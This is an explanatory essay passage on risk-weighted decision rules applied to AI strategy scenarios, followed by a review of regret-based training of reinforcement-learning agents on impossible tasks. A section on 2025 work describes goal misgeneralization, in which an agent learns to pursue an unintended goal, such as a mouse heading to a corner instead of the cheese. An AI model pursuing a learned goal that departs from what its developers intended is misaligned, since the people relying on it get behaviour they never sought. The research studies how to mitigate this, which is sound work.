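Expected value ignores futile scenarios because it adds up the scenarios separately, and a rule can use probabilities without doing that. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends one called risk-weighted expected utility. As Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, explains, the rule starts from the worst payoff an option could bring and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function R of the chance of doing at least that well. With two possible payoffs and a chance p of the better one, the score is

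worst + R(p) × (best − worst).

If R(p) = p, this is expected value. If R(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets a weight lower than its probability. Maximin is the extreme case, in which uncertain improvements get no weight.

Suppose one strategy guarantees a mediocre future worth 60, while another has a 75% chance of the best future, worth 100, and a 25% chance of extinction, worth 0. With R(p) = p², the secure strategy scores 60 and the gamble scores 0.75² × 100 = 56.25, so the secure strategy wins. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that AI is safe by default, in which case both strategies lead to 100. The secure strategy then scores 60 + 0.5² × 40 = 70. The gamble reaches 100 with a probability of 87.5%, so it scores 0.875² × 100, or about 76.6. Adding a scenario in which the two strategies do equally well has reversed their order. Expected value favours the gamble in both cases,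 by 75 to 60 and then by 87.5 to 80.

A 50% chance of doom would not have reversed the order, because with R(p) = p² both scores are multiplied by a quarter. Other risk functions can reverse it. If R(p) is the average of p and p², a certain 70 beats a 75% chance of 100, by 70 to 65.6. With a 90% chance of doom added to both, the gamble wins by 4.03 to 3.85.

The effect also appears in the running table. The table below compares the Safety push with Pause as "Safe by default" becomes more likely, with "Technique decides" 1.5 times as likely as "Time decides" and every entry treated as a definite future.

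| Chance of Safe by default | Expected value: Safety push | Expected value: Pause | Risk-weighted: Safety push | Risk-weighted: Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 58 | 48 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 80 | 79 | 67 | 67.3 |
| 80% | 92 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Under Buchak's rule, someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well chooses the Safety push. Someone who assigns the same probabilities to the pivotal scenarios but has no confidence that AI will be safe by default chooses Pause. This result depends on treating each entry as a definite future. If each entry is instead a probability of the best future, with extinction otherwise, the score depends only on the overall probability of survival, and the rule always agrees with expected value.

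#### The case for such sensitivity

Buchak argues that a reasonable decision depends on how much a person values each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far the person chooses to favour a guarantee of something decent over a chance of something excellent. Two people could agree on every value and probability and still make that last choice differently, and she thinks it is wrong to apply one answer to both, as expected value does.

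Buchak's best-known evidence is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents it as a draw from the numbers 1 to 100.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $1 million | $1 million | Same for both bets |
| Risky bet | $0 | $5 million | Same for both bets |

Most people take the safe bet, which guarantees them $1 million, when the numbers from 12 to 100 pay $1 million on either bet, but they take the risky bet when those numbers pay nothing. The column for those numbers is futile in both cases, since its payoff doesn't depend on the bet chosen. Expected value can't produce both choices, whatever values are assigned to the prizes. Buchak's rule can, with R(p) = p² and values of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. The safe bet then scores 1 against 0.9901 for the risky bet when the last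 column pays $1 million, and the risky bet scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for the safe bet when it pays nothing.

The AI example has a similar appeal. The gamble carries a 25% chance of extinction before the safe scenario is added and 12.5% afterwards. A government that would never accept the first risk might accept the second in return for a better future, so the overall level of danger can seem relevant to judging a strategy even where the strategy does not affect it.

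Buchak also draws on a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Under expected value, people dislike risk because extra money is worth less to them as they grow richer. Rabin showed that if this is the reason, someone who would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth would also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all, which hardly anyone would do.

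#### The case against it

The most practically important objection is that the rule can make free evidence unwelcome, which expected value never does. Suppose a free study would reveal, before the choice, whether AI is safe by default. If the study shows that it is not, a follower of the rule with R(p) = p² takes the secure 60. Running the study therefore offers equal chances of 100 and 60, which the rule scores at 70, while choosing the gamble without the study scores 76.6. Unless followers can commit to the gamble beforehand, they will prefer not to have the study run. This violation of the sure-thing principle matters because the field spends heavily on finding out how dangerous AI is.

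Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, dispute the claim that Buchak's rule explains the Allais choices. The rule's scores change when an analyst groups outcomes together. A bet with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9 under R(p) = p². If the analyst merges 0 and 1 into a single outcome worth their own risk-weighted score of 1/4, the bet scores 4/9. Expected value gives the same total either way. Buchak's rule therefore has to be applied to complete final outcomes, as Buchak accepts. Winning a million dollars is not a complete final outcome, since the winner may still fall ill or lose the money.

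Thoma and Weisberg represent the rest of a person's life as a bell curve around each prize, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the first million adds 1. With R(p) = p², the safe bet now loses even when the last column pays a million, scoring 0.887 to the risky bet's 0.900. The risky bet wins in both cases, as it does under expected value with the same values for the prizes. Thoma and Weisberg could recover the usual choices only by assuming an implausibly predictable life or a very specific risk function. They also think p² is extreme, since a person who used it for small sums would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Buchak (2017) defends her theory's treatment of the Allais choices against them in *Replies to Commentators*, and Thoma and Weisberg say that better models may exist.

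Their criticism also applies to the AI example. A "secure" future worth 60 would still be exposed to wars, pandemics and other accidents that the strategy does not affect, and the calculation would have to include them in full. The entries in the running table may already be averages over such events, and averages do not contain enough information to apply Buchak's rule.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs makes a related complaint, that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak denies that they are irrational but grants that the criticisms bring out some drawbacks of her theory. The loss would be considerable in AI strategy. Two people who differ wildly over the chance that AI is safe by default can still agree on a strategy if they use expected value, but under Buchak's rule they may have to settle that disagreement first.

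## What happens when learning agents are trained on unsolvable tasks

Decision theorists compare these rules by argument, but researchers who train AI agents can also compare them by experiment. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Nobody can write every situation an agent might meet by hand, so many researchers use another program to generate tasks. Some of these tasks will be impossible, such as a maze with walls all round the goal. An impossible task is a futile scenario because the agent scores zero whatever it does. Its effect on training depends on what the researchers reward the generator for.

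Dennis and colleagues matched three ways of generating tasks to three of the rules that Milnor studied, treating the agent's possible policies as the options and the tasks as the scenarios.

| Training method | Tasks the generator produces | Decision rule | Effect of an impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | Any, with equal chance | Equal weighting | Wastes practice time |
| Worst-case training | Those where the learner scores lowest | Maximin | Earns the generator the highest reward |
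| Regret training | Those where the learner falls furthest short of the best score | Minimax regret | Earns the generator nothing |

When training tasks are chosen at random, impossible ones do not change the ranking of policies, but if nine in ten are impossible, the agent gets a tenth of the useful practice. Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for worst-case training, because a single one gives every policy a worst score of zero. All policies then tie, as the three strategies did under maximin once the table included the Doomed column.

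### A second agent as the yardstick

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score in each task, which researchers usually don't know. The 2020 method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, estimates it with a second learning agent. In their main experiments, the tasks were mazes on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and an agent could see only a small area around itself. Each round of training had five steps:

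1. The generator places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The learner and the second agent each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. The generator and the second agent receive that regret as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.
5. All three adjust their behaviour, and the next round begins.

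In some runs, the two maze agents trained on their ordinary scores instead, but the generator always trained on regret.

An agent that reached the goal scored 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and an agent that failed scored zero. The table gives example scores with a limit of 250 steps.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
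| Both reach the goal in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Only the second agent reaches it, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only the second agent reaches it, in 200 steps | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

A generator rewarded for the learner's failure would rate the first, third and fourth mazes equally, because the learner scores zero in all of them. A generator rewarded for regret gets no reward for the first and the most for the third, which is the easiest maze the learner still fails. Once the learner can solve that maze, the generator has to find a harder one, so the tasks get harder as the learner improves.

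Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner ends up with a minimax-regret policy if the generator and second agent act as one team and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Training may never reach equilibrium. They also tried replacing the second agent with whichever of several agents was doing best, expecting a stronger benchmark to help. The results were worse, which they attribute to the generator and second agent being unable to coordinate.

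### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. They trained agents with each method from five random seeds and gave each agent ten attempts at every maze. In a maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, the worst-case agents in 10% and the agents trained on random tasks in none. In a harder one called Maze, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of attempts and the other agents in none.

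Only the comparison with worst-case training bears on impossible tasks, because that method used the same kind of generator and learner as PAIRED and differed only in lacking the second agent. Random training probably failed for a different reason, since randomly placed blocks rarely form long walls and corridors. Five seeds is a small sample, and even the PAIRED agents failed most attempts at the two mazes. All three methods did well on the easiest test mazes, although worst-case training did clearly worse on one with 50 blocks.

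In a second experiment, the learner controlled a simulated hopping robot and the generator could apply forces to its joints. The limit on those forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds. Once the worst-case generator had full strength, it could make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED generator had the same strength but kept the task solvable. Robots trained with it also coped better when their mass and the friction of the ground changed.

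Ignoring impossible tasks is a disadvantage when nearly all the tasks are impossible. Dennis and colleagues tried another design for the maze generator, which went through the grid square by square, placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. The longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual design. They suspect that the new generator produced mostly impossible mazes at the start, so regret was zero nearly everywhere and gave the generator no guidance on how to improve. Another possible cause is that choosing the agent or the goal a second time moved it to the current square, so a generator acting at random would often leave both near the end of the grid, a few steps apart.

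### Tasks with regret that no policy can remove

A solvable task can also disrupt regret training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. Reaching the goal scores 1 and going to the wrong end scores −1. If the agent goes left with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q in the first maze and 2q in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when q is one half, where both equal 1, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1.

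Suppose the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9. The table compares two agents that both toss a coin in the T-mazes.

| | T-maze, goal left | T-maze, goal right | Ordinary maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks the two agents equally. A generator that seeks the highest regret will also keep producing T-mazes after the learner has nothing more to learn from them, and stop producing the ordinary mazes that the learner could still learn to solve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It does not contradict the proof about futile scenarios, since the choice of direction makes a large difference in each T-maze. The problem comes from treating two indistinguishable situations as separate columns, as with the shortcut and the agreement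 earlier. An analyst willing to assume the goal is equally likely to be at either end could average the two T-mazes into one column, where going left and going right both score 0. That column would be futile for these two agents, so the comparison would depend on the ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues propose a different remedy, which needs no probabilities. They train a minimax-regret policy, then fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the tasks the generator has chosen. They apply minimax regret to the remaining tasks under that constraint and repeat until no tasks are left. The largest regret overall does not rise, and each round lowers the worst regret on the remaining tasks or leaves it unchanged. This resembles comparing second-largest regrets, except that it can improve behaviour only in situations the agent can distinguish from those already settled.

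ReMiDi, an approximate version of the method, was tested over ten seeds in each of several settings. In one, the agent had to pull the right lever out of 64, scoring 1 for success and −1 for failure. The generator could hide which lever was right, which also made the scores ten times as large. Random guessing then scores about −9.7 on average, while the best possible score is 10, so no policy can avoid a regret of about 19.7. When the right lever is visible, regret is never more than 2, so an agent can ignore the visible answer and still satisfy minimax regret. Standard regret training produced an agent that did little better than guess even when it could see the answer, while ReMiDi's agent always pulled the right lever. With the lever hidden, both succeeded about once in 64 attempts.

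In a test on simulated robots, the generator could choose between a walking task and a task that required an arbitrary action the agent had no way to know. ReMiDi scored 257 on the Ant robot and 344 on the Walker robot, while standard regret training scored −50 and 126.

Beukman and colleagues built these settings to show the problem, and they say it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy can do well at every task, so there is no unavoidable regret. Crude estimates of regret can also hide the problem, so it may get worse as the estimates improve.

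### Impossible tasks in work from 2025

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies the rule to goal misgeneralization, a concern in AI safety. An agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training and then pursue it competently where the two differ. In the paper's example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find cheese, but it fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

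If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, ignoring it there lowers the average score by at most 0.01. Training that maximises the average can therefore stop at a policy that goes to the corner. Minimax regret counts the full loss in those mazes, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum also comes close to the best average score on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. If it can't, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy can remove, as in the T-mazes.

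The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Agents trained on random mazes kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. All the regret methods tested succeeded when it was elsewhere in only 1%, and some succeeded at lower rates. These methods kept a store of high-regret mazes for the agent to practise on. In some generated mazes the agent could not reach the cheese, so every policy was equally good. All the methods soon dropped these futile mazes from the store.

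The regret methods' weak point was their estimate of the best score. One approach used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a maze, and another calculated the true best score from the maze's layout. In a harder game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the first estimate was often too low because the agent rarely found a good result. With that estimate, one of the regret methods did worse than random training. With the true best score, the same regret method trained the agent to pursue the intended goal even when only one in 100,000 tasks was informative.

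Tasks can also be unsolvable in teamwork, when an agent's partner makes success impossible. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that every policy has zero regret with such a partner, so these partners don't affect minimax-regret training. They then compare minimax-regret training with worst-case training, assuming that no partner makes all policies score the same. This assumption removes the main argument against worst-case training.

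One test used three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. An agent can score at most 3 points against a partner who always betrays, compared with 15 against one who always cooperates. Worst-case training concentrated on the partner who always betrays and produced an agent that mostly betrayed and had not learned to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret on the training partners was 9.0, compared with 3.8 for the agent produced by regret training. The partner who always betrays caused this without being strictly futile, since scores against that partner still ranged from 0 to 3.

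In a cooking game, however, worst-case training did better on most measures. With new partners trained by the researchers, it averaged 196 points against 172 for regret training, although regret training had the lower maximum regret (248 against 266). With a separate set of partners from a standard benchmark, worst-case training did better on both measures. These averages come from three seeds. Villin and colleagues suggest that their estimates of the best possible score with each partner, which took a lot of computing, were too rough. Regret training may therefore have little or no advantage when there are no impossible scenarios and the best scores are uncertain.

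### Treating unsolved tasks as unsolvable

All the practical methods estimate the best achievable score, and the estimate determines which tasks count as impossible. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the usual estimates favour easy tasks. For example, an estimate based on the highest score so far cannot reveal regret until the agent has made a good attempt, which is unlikely in the hardest tasks.

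Their alternative uses the agent's own running forecast of its final score. It gives a task a high rating when the agent forecast a good score at some point and then did much worse. If the forecasts are too optimistic, an impossible maze could get a high rating. They therefore set the rating to zero for any task the agent has never solved, and call such tasks "approximately unsolvable".

This measure worked much better than the older estimates in mazes where the agent had to fetch a key to open a door. Only a small share of random mazes required the key. A method that replays stored mazes performed very poorly with either of two older estimates, but with this measure it ranked second over eight runs, behind only the researchers' new generator.

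The rule may still discard tasks that are only hard. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that solves a task once in a hundred attempts has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. Once the task is rated zero, the agent may get no more practice on it and may never improve enough to show that it was possible. A lucky success, or skill gained on similar tasks, can raise the rating again. PAIRED has the same weakness, because a maze that the second agent never solves gets zero regret even if a route exists.

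### What carries over to AI strategy

Generators and governments calculate regret in the same way, and their estimates can go wrong in the same way. The list of options in a payoff table serves the same purpose as PAIRED's second agent, because the analyst treats the best payoff among the listed options as the best anyone could achieve. Leaving out a good option, as the running table did before it included the Verified global halt, can make regret look too small but never too large.

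Optimistic forecasts cause the opposite error. The Halt's payoff of 60 is an untested forecast, like those that could give an impossible maze a high rating. If the payoff is too high, the Doomed scenario will seem to matter more than it does. Mead and colleagues' rule guards against optimism by requiring a success first. Applied to AI strategy, this requirement would rule out every untried option and discourage people from looking for new ones in the scenarios that seem most hopeless.

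An agent in training can fail thousands of mazes with almost no consequence, and its failures are evidence about which ones are impossible. Researchers can also check a maze by searching for a route. Neither is possible for the Doomed column, because humanity may get only one attempt and no algorithm can work out the best achievable payoff. For a strategy that nobody has attempted, n is 0 and the formula gives 1 whatever p is, so the lack of successes so far is not evidence about whether the strategy would work.
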